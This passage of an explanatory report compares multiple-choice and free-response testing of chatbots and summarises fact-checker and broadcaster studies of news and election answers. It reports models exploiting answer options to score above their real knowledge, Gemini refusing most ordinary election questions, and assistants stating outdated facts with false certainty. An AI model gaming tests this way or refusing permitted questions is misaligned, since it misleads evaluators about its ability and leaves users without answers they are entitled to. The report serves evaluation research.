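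The test always included options, so it cannot show how much each cause contributed. Asking the same questions without search or options would measure how well the models answer from training alone, and showing the options without the questions would measure how well they can pick the correct answer from the options alone.

Other results suggest that older knowledge doesn't fully explain the difference. In LLMLagBench, where models write their answers, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 earned almost no points on events after their knowledge ended. But LLMLagBench excluded questions that people could have answered years earlier, and the BBC questions had no such filter. Without search, GPT-5 also scored about the same on the Hindi questions as on those about the US and Canada, around 60%. BBC Hindi covers more local stories, which should be less familiar to the model, so the similar scores may mean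 that the options were easy to guess. They could also mean that the Hindi questions asked for more background facts.

A score of 55% on a multiple-choice news quiz doesn't show that a model knows any recent news. A model without search that was honest about its limits should have declined many of these questions, but the quiz didn't include an option to decline.

### Working backwards from the options

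Models that reason at length before answering seem to benefit most from seeing the answer options. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, mostly of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Large models scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they wrote an answer without them. The gain was generally larger for reasoning models, though OpenAI's o3 had less room to improve because it already scored 77% without options.

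Working out an answer and then choosing the closest option, as GPT-5 did with the gun licences, explained only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them. Raman and colleagues found that models also used clues in the options and combined them with the question. Making the wrong options harder did not reliably prevent this. Multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to free-response performance if a model finished its reasoning before it saw the options and then had to choose immediately.

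The large gains probably don't apply to questions about changing facts. Raman and colleagues could compare formats only where a program could check the written answer, which favours questions whose answers are numbers or formulas. A model can test a number by substituting it into an equation, but it can't do that with the name "Andy Burnham". The 16-point gap in the news test is a better guide for current events.

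Newer models show the same pattern in calculations. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 670 problems in atmospheric science, first with four options and then with an instruction to write a program that computes the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.5% with options and 62% without, even when any answer within 20% of the reference counted as correct. Across six models, a gap of 12 to 27 points remained after the researchers corrected for guessing and removed problems with faulty reference answers. Models often computed the same wrong value in both formats and, when given options, picked the nearest one. For the weakest models, some of the gap may reflect difficulty in writing a working program.

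A list of options also limits which errors a test can record. An invented name such as "Thomas Ardley" will never appear among the options, so a model that would have invented it must choose something else. The version of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, adds that the wrong option a model chooses often misrepresents its actual mistake. If a test lists Keir Starmer to catch stale answers, some models that choose him might have written "Rishi Sunak" or an invented name without the list. Counting the choices would then overstate how often models give that stale answer.

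### Grading written answers by matching

Test designers have often preferred multiple choice because a program can grade it. Answer matching is another automatic method. The tested model is given only the question and writes an answer, and a second model checks whether that answer means the same as the reference answer. SimpleQA's grader works in a similar way but has a separate grade for abstentions.

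Chandak and colleagues compared several grading methods on competition mathematics problems, where a program can check the written answers. The table shows how well each method agreed with that program about which questions a model got right, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by a small Qwen3 model | 0.97 |
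| Grading by DeepSeek-V3 without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, with each option judged separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

In most of the disagreements for ordinary multiple choice, the model chose the right option but could not produce the answer. Chandak and colleagues also had people grade 800 written responses to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The best matching models agreed with a human grader about as well as two human graders agreed with each other. Matching cost no more than multiple choice, because models write longer responses when given options.

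This agreement shows that a model can compare two answers about as well as a person can, but not that the reference answer is right. Even a perfect matcher will accept an outdated answer if the reference is out of date too. A grader without a reference answer relies on its own knowledge, which may also be out of date. For changing facts, the safest approach is to match against a reference answer that someone has checked for the date of the test.

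Multiple choice also needs current reference answers, but a list of options can hide an outdated one. Suppose the options date from June and do not include Burnham. A well-informed model can't give the right answer and might choose Starmer, the most recent name available. The test would mark this correct, and nobody would notice the problem. In free response, several good models would write "Burnham" and fail, which might prompt someone to check the reference. Ran and colleagues found a similar effect when they removed problems with faulty reference answers. Scores rose by 6 to 18 points without options but by only 2 to 6 points with them.

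Answer matching also requires a question with one clear answer, or a list of every acceptable answer. More than half of the questions that Chandak and colleagues considered did not meet this requirement once the answer options were removed. The researchers did not test whether a model could wrongly be marked correct for giving a vague answer or several answers at once, such as "Starmer or Burnham".

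### When the format changes the ranking

High multiple-choice scores might not matter much if the format still ranked models correctly, but two comparisons differ on whether it does. Suzgun and colleagues found the same ranking of six chatbots in both formats, whichever model did the grading. Chandak and colleagues compared 17 models and found that several changed places when they had to write their answers. Gemma 3 27B and a reasoning model built from Llama 70B fell considerably in the rankings on MMLU-Pro. Some models designed mainly for chat, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, moved up.

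These results are compatible. Removing the options changes a ranking only if some models lose enough more than others to close the gap between them. In the news test, the weakest chatbot, GPT-4o mini, lost about 22 points without options, while Gemini 3 Pro lost 11 and Grok 4 lost 13. The leading models lost less, so removing the options mostly widened the gaps. Chandak and colleagues tested more models with similar scores, and included both reasoning and chat models. If reasoning models gain more from options, as Raman and colleagues found, including both types would make changes in the ranking more likely.

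The stable ranking in the news test is also limited evidence because it comes from six chatbots on a single day, and Gemini 3 Pro's result covers only 100 of the 150 questions. If two chatbots' multiple-choice scores differ only slightly, their order may not hold in free response.

### The case for repairing multiple choice

Balepur and colleagues would keep multiple choice because they consider it a reasonable test of whether a model can check or compare answers. They argue that many of its faults come from careless design. Educators have long had rules for writing clear questions and plausible wrong options, but few AI benchmarks follow them. Balepur and colleagues also recommend replacing questions regularly to keep the answers out of training data. Regular replacement would also help with changing facts.

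They describe three scoring methods from education that discourage guessing:

- Negative marking deducts points for a wrong answer and allows the test-taker to abstain.
- Probability scoring asks for a level of confidence in each option.
- Elimination scoring asks the test-taker to remove wrong options until it is no longer sure.

Negative marking is closely related to the guessing correction. With five options, deducting a quarter of a point per error makes blind guessing worth nothing on average. The 86.9% score in the news test becomes 86.9 − 13.1/4, or about 84, the same as under the correction. This is also the penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose for a threshold of t = 0.2. But the deduction is too small to make a model abstain whenever it is unsure. A model that can narrow five options to two has a 50% chance of being right, so it still gains on average by guessing. Discouraging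 that guess would take a deduction of more than one point per error.

The other two methods could record doubts about a changing fact more directly than a single choice does. A model with a May cutoff, asked in October who the prime minister is, could give Starmer a probability of 80% and divide the remaining 20% among the other names. Under elimination scoring, it might eliminate Truss and Sunak but keep Starmer and Burnham.

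Badly written questions can also make multiple-choice scores too low. *BenchMarker* (2026), which presents a toolkit for finding such flaws, reports that ten models scored lower on questions that broke two or more rules of good writing, and higher on questions that had probably appeared in their training data. Suzgun and colleagues give an example from their own test. The BBC had reported that a television series cost "less than C$5m" per episode, but the correct option was C$5m. Claude 4.5 Sonnet found the right description in two sources and then chose C$3.6m. "Less than C$5 million" would have been correct in free response.

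Some models do worse with options even when the questions are clear. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models on 60 descriptions of medical symptoms. The models had to recommend one of four levels of care, from staying at home to going to an emergency department. When the patients described their symptoms in everyday language, the smallest model did better without options and the two larger models did better with them.

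| Model | With options | Free response |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.0% | 71.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81.7% | 71.7% |

The third model, Qwen3 8B, scored 6.7 points lower in free response, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Gemma 3 4B's main error with multiple-choice options was to recommend seeing a doctor within a few weeks when the patient needed one within 24 to 48 hours. When the researchers changed which letter stood for which recommendation, its average score rose to 69.8%, almost the same as in free response, so its low score came largely from the original arrangement of the options. With only 60 cases, the exact differences are uncertain, but they show that free response is not always harder.

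The study also found answers that did not fit any lettered option. In four cases, Gemma 3 12B gave conditional advice, such as going to an emergency department if blood pressure was above a certain level and to a clinic if it was lower. A doctor judged three of these replies appropriate. The dated answer with a warning would not fit a list of names either.

### What each format can show about admitting ignorance

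Whether a test can detect an admission of ignorance depends on both its format and its grades:

| Format | What happens to "I don't know" | What the test can show |
|---|---|---|
| Options with no way to abstain | The model cannot give this answer | Whether the model can pick out the right answer |
| Options that include "I don't know" | The model can choose it | Whether the model abstains when offered the chance |
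| Free response, graded right or wrong | It counts as an error | Whether the model can produce the right answer |
| Free response, with a grade for abstention | The grader counts it separately | Whether the model admits ignorance in its own words |

Adding an "I don't know" option is the easiest improvement, and several tests described in earlier sections already have one. FinDendro goes further by pairing every value with both a claim to know it and a denial. But an explicit option shows that abstaining is allowed, which a user's question rarely does, so a model that chooses "I don't know" from a list may still invent an answer in conversation.

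Models also differ widely in how often they choose the option. On the Arctic questions, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol almost never chose it, while ChatGPT Astra chose it for most of them. Scoring only the letter a model chooses can also miss an honest explanation. In the news test, Claude 4.5 Sonnet pointed out false premises but then chose an ordinary answer.

A model may also choose an "I don't know" option for reasons unrelated to what it knows. Raman and colleagues tested a similar option by replacing one of the options in each question with a statement that no other option was correct. The statement was true for a quarter of the four-option questions. When reasoning models saw the options without the question, they chose the statement 56% of the time, often because they suspected a trick. They were more selective when they also saw the question, but still missed many cases where the statement was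 true. A DeepSeek R1 model with 70 billion weights chose it in only 58% of those cases. Models may not choose "I don't know" equally often, since it is a claim about the model rather than the other options. To check whether a model chooses it even when it knows the answer, a tester could include easy questions and measure how often the model abstains on them.

Free response with a separate grade for abstention is the closest of these formats to ordinary use. It is also the only one that distinguishes between an invented name, an outdated name and an admission of ignorance. If the tester then asks the same question with options, the second answer can reveal partial knowledge that the first did not.

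A correct multiple-choice answer doesn't prove that an earlier "I don't know" was dishonest. A model with a May cutoff might say that it does not know who became prime minister in July 2026, and then pick Burnham from a list because the other three had already held the office. Its first answer was accurate, and the list then gave it information that it did not have before.

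## How fact-checkers and broadcasters judge chatbots' answers

Fact-checkers, broadcasters and election researchers read a chatbot's whole reply and grade it against written criteria, because a reply can contain the right name and still mislead. Comparing the reply with a reference answer works well when it is a single name such as "Andy Burnham", but chatbots usually write several sentences or paragraphs, with links and sometimes a caveat.

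On 30 May 2025, the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked Microsoft's Copilot who the Pope was. Copilot answered that the current Pope was Francis, then added that he had died on 21 April. A program that checks for the correct answer, "Leo XIV", would only mark this reply wrong. A human reviewer can also note that Copilot reported Francis's death but still named him as the current Pope. The example comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), the alliance of public broadcasters that coordinated it.

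A human grader can also find fault with a reply that matches the answer key. Full Fact found that several chatbots gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied to the whole country. If the answer key contained only the rule for England, a reply giving that rule would match it and still mislead a reader in Scotland.

### Full Fact's benchmark

Full Fact's staff spent ten weeks in 2026 putting the same questions to leading AI models every day. They scored the answers against five criteria:

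- Factuality: the claims are accurate, reflect the evidence and include no hallucinations.
- Transparency: the chatbot expresses uncertainty, names good sources, admits its limitations and separates fact from opinion.
- Timeliness: the information is current, and the model recognises when its knowledge may be stale.
- Consistency: the answer stays materially the same from day to day and when the wording of the question changes.
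- Civic responsibility: answers on democratic questions are balanced, do not spread misinformation and help people to take part.

The transparency and timeliness criteria both cover admissions of ignorance. Under them, the answer "Keir Starmer as of May 2026. That may have changed" would presumably lose marks in October for being out of date but gain some for including the date and the warning. "Keir Starmer" alone would not gain those marks. SimpleQA's grader would probably mark both answers incorrect.

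The first report, from October 2026, covers 22 questions, ranging from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. It tested five models, according to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*. The models answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. But they sometimes presented outdated information as current, or missed a change in a policy or a figure. Full Fact says such errors matter most when they concern people's rights or benefits. The chatbots also named their sources inconsistently, and one model "abandoned a coherent answer altogether".

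As the report's title, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, suggests, asking a chatbot the same question every day can reveal that its answers are unreliable. Someone who tested it on only one of those days would record either an error or a correct answer and miss the inconsistency. Daily answers can also show how long a chatbot takes to pick up a change, such as a new prime minister. They do not show why an answer changed, since the search may have found different pages, the developer may have updated the product, or the model may vary from one reply to the next.

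Asking 22 questions a day for ten weeks produces 1,540 answers per model. That is plenty for measuring consistency, but each question still makes up about 4.5% of the test. Results from only 22 questions are weak evidence of how often a chatbot is wrong on other subjects.

In an earlier Full Fact trial, which began in February 2026, reporters who were about to publish a fact check asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models a neutral question about the claim. They asked again after publication. They found 39 major errors in five months, but this count does not show how often the chatbots were wrong. Some chatbots corrected their answers after publication, often citing the fact check. Grok withdrew a false quotation it had attributed to Zohran Mamdani, but then denied that he was the mayor of New York, an office he had held since January.

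OpenAI fairly objected that Full Fact had used the API and not the version of ChatGPT that most people use. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date, and said that when it repeated the test, its website "consistently debunked" the same claims. But Google ran its test after Full Fact had contacted it, when fact checks of the claims were already online, so the test does not show how the website would have answered while the claims were new.

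### More than 3,000 answers about the news

In the broadcasters' much broader study, 22 organisations in 18 countries put 30 shared questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in late May and early June 2025. Some organisations added their own questions. Journalists rated each answer for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and any slant the assistant had added. For each criterion, they could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". According to DW, a German broadcaster that took part, the journalists did not know which assistant had written each answer (*AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals*, 2025).

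Of the 2,709 graded answers to the shared questions, 45% had at least one significant issue and 81% had an issue of some kind.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

The assistants hardly differed in accuracy. Each had significant accuracy issues in 18% to 22% of its answers. Gemini did much worse overall because of its sourcing. In 42% of its answers it gave no link to a specific page, and in 54% it made an attribution, such as "according to Radio France," that was false or impossible to check.

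The prompts probably contributed to this. Every question began with a request such as "Use DW sources where possible", and the EBU and BBC suggest that Gemini may have responded by naming the broadcaster without using its reporting. Most users don't make such requests, so they would probably see fewer false attributions. Without Gemini, the share of answers with a significant issue falls from 45% to about 34%.

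Outdated information was one of the most common accuracy problems. ChatGPT and Gemini still named Francis as Pope. In response to DW, ChatGPT named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had replaced him. When asked who had won Portugal's legislative elections, Copilot described the 2024 vote instead of the one held in May 2025.

Some of these errors are hard to catch with an answer key. Copilot's answer to "Should I be worried about the bird flu?" included the claim that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. The question has no single reference answer and the claim matched its source, so only someone who checked the article's date would notice that the news was almost 20 years old.

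The graders also recorded misplaced confidence. When a Finnish and a Portuguese broadcaster asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini denied that this had happened and suggested that the user was thinking of a film. In fact, two astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days after their spacecraft malfunctioned. The chatbots that denied the capture of Maduro made the same mistake.

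The assistants declined 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in an earlier BBC study. The EBU and BBC see the fall as a sign of over-confidence. But Copilot told the Norwegian broadcaster NRK that a well-known criminal case was "off-limits", which looks like a policy refusal, and fewer of those would be an improvement. The study's accompanying toolkit lists both refusing legitimate questions and sounding over-confident as faults. The graders wanted answers that explained the limits of what anyone knew. One BBC journalist complained that Gemini had filled such a gap with explanation instead of admitting "we don't know".

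Quality may have improved between the two studies. Among the BBC's own answers, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37%. However, the second study's questions had to be set further in advance, so they probably covered fewer developing stories, which are the hardest for assistants.

### Answers to voters

Assistants were once much more likely to decline questions about elections. The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* tested three chatbots on 100 questions in the two weeks before the British election of July 2024. Gemini gave no answer to 90 of the questions, while Perplexity answered all 100 and ChatGPT answered 99. Perplexity was right 83% of the time and ChatGPT 78%.

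Google seems to have restricted Gemini's answers by the subject of the question, not by how likely Gemini was to get it right. Of the ten questions Gemini answered, it got two wrong and one partly wrong. Some of its refusals were more candid than the claim to be "still learning". One began, "I can't help with responses on elections and political figures right now".

By 2026, assistants almost always answered. de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, tested six models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation. In June, they collected 2,400 answers about elections in ten US states, half in English and half in Spanish, with web search available. Three-quarters of the questions were ordinary ones that a voter might ask, such as how to vote by mail. For these, the researchers first compiled a full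 answer from official sources, including deadlines, exceptions and coming changes to the law. Their grades separate stale answers from other errors:

| Grade | What it means | Share in English |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, specific and clear | Current, and complete for the question | 71% |
| Incomplete or hedging | The main answer is right, but a voter who relied on it could miss a deadline or a required step | 16% |
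| Outdated | Old dates or superseded law, presented as current | 6% |
| Inaccurate | Contradicts the checked answer or invents a requirement | 6% |

The researchers had a separate code for declined questions, but these shares leave almost no room for it.

GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of the English questions and Gemini 3.5 Flash to 84%. The other four models, from Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta, scored between 61% and 66%. DeepSeek V4 Pro relied most on old information, with 20% of its English answers outdated. It described the current election cycle as 2025 in 36 answers across both languages.

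Every model except Gemini 3.5 Flash gave an outdated answer on a small detail of Arizona election law, the time a voter has to confirm a postal ballot signature that does not match the one on file. The limit used to be five business days after the election, but a temporary law changed it to five calendar days for elections from 2024 to 2026. For the election on Tuesday 3 November 2026, a simple count puts the deadline on Sunday the 8th instead of Tuesday the 10th, so a voter who relied on the old limit could have been two days late.

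A missing caveat is even easier to overlook. Utah asks voters to write a four-digit identification number on a postal ballot, but in 2026 officials can still accept a ballot without it by checking the signature. When the question was about this rule, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of 36 answers to three broader questions about voting by mail, only nine mentioned the number, and only four of those explained the signature check. Testing only the direct question would have correctly shown that the models knew the rule, but that knowledge is of little help to a voter who does not know to ask about it.

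In Spanish, the share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% to 55%, mainly because the models left out more details. Only a third of the answers without citations were complete, probably because the model had not searched the web.

de la Fuente and colleagues describe a recurring "false certainty": models gave definite answers about rules that were conditional or had recently changed, without mentioning that possibility. They recommend that developers train models to express uncertainty in these cases. A useful warning would name the doubtful detail, because a general reminder to check with election officials would not tell an Arizona voter that the deadline was the part to check.

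A later study found a similar error rate. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), an account of NPR's reporting, 13.9% of seven chatbots' answers about voting in October were outdated or inaccurate, compared with 12% in the June study. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the NPR report. The two studies used different questions and products, so the similar results may be a coincidence.

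### How much depends on the graders

Written criteria leave room for judgement. Before the 2024 election, ChatGPT correctly named three party leaders but listed Humza Yousaf as head of the Scottish National Party, a post he had left in May. The Reuters Institute graded the reply incorrect but acknowledged that a more lenient grader could have called it partly correct. Somebody still has to choose the rule for grading such replies, even if an automatic grader can apply it more uniformly.

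Some organisations may also grade more strictly than others. DW found significant issues in 53% of the answers it graded and the BBC in 37%, although both asked their questions in English. The two broadcasters were grading different answers, however, because the BBC's figure includes some questions of its own and each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its own reporting. Having both newsrooms grade the same answers would show how much of the gap comes from the graders.

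The grading criteria can be wrong for a particular question. De la Fuente and colleagues asked both ordinary questions and leading ones about election fraud, and checked whether replies to the leading ones refuted the false claim. Models did so for 91% of the English prompts. Five of the six did not refute the claim in a question about "ballot harvesting", the collection of other people's postal ballots, in North Carolina. But the prompts on this subject referred to a real case, in which officials ordered a new election in the state's 9th congressional district after illegal handling of postal ballots in 2018. A model that declined to refute the whole claim may have given the more truthful answer.

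The choice of questions also affects the totals. De la Fuente and colleagues picked states partly because their rules had recently changed or were in dispute, and they warn that the results do not represent the whole country. Their test is therefore well suited to finding stale answers but not to estimating how common they are. They also ran each prompt only once, so they could not tell whether a model that answered incorrectly would have answered correctly on another day.

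News organisations have an interest in the results. Assistants draw readers away from their websites, and the CBC and Radio-Canada, which graded answers for the study, are suing OpenAI over copyright. The EBU's members are pressing regulators to act. Hiding the assistants' names prevents graders from favouring one company, but it can't stop them from judging all four harshly. Broadcasters may care more than users do about a false attribution to their own newsroom. This possible bias doesn't cast doubt on the individual errors, since anyone can check who was Pope in May 2025, but it matters more for the percentages, which depend on where graders draw the line between "some" and "significant".

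Finally, the products change faster than people can grade them. Journalists in the broadcasters' study reported that a single reply could take several hours to check. They graded ChatGPT running on GPT-4o and Gemini running on 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI and Google have since replaced those models several times. In *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, Full Fact promises to keep asking the same questions and publish the results in full, which would let readers see whether a score changed because of a new model.

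### How 45% and 95% can both be right

Suzgun and colleagues tested chatbots on single facts from BBC news, and the best ones picked the correct answer from five options about 95% of the time. The broadcasters instead judged whole replies about the news and found at least one significant issue in 45% of them.

Suppose that each claim in a reply has a 95% chance of being right, and that errors are independent. The chance that a reply with n claims contains at least one error is:

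1 − 0.95ⁿ

If a chatbot gets each claim right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, a reply with four claims has a 19% chance of containing at least one error. A reply with twelve claims has a 46% chance.

Factual errors also account for less than half of the broadcasters' total. 20% of the answers had a significant problem with accuracy, and another 25% were counted for poor sourcing, missing context or similar faults, which a multiple-choice test cannot record. The news test also used newer models, and its scores fell to about 70% when the chatbots had to write their answers.

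The results also varied with the type of question. The broadcasters included some questions with no agreed answer, such as whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator. On the most straightforward question, how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, only 9% of the answers had a significant issue other than sourcing, which is close to the 5% error rate of the best chatbots in the multiple-choice test. Another question asked for the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, also a single number, but one that news reports had kept revising. For that question, 47% of the answers had a significant issue.
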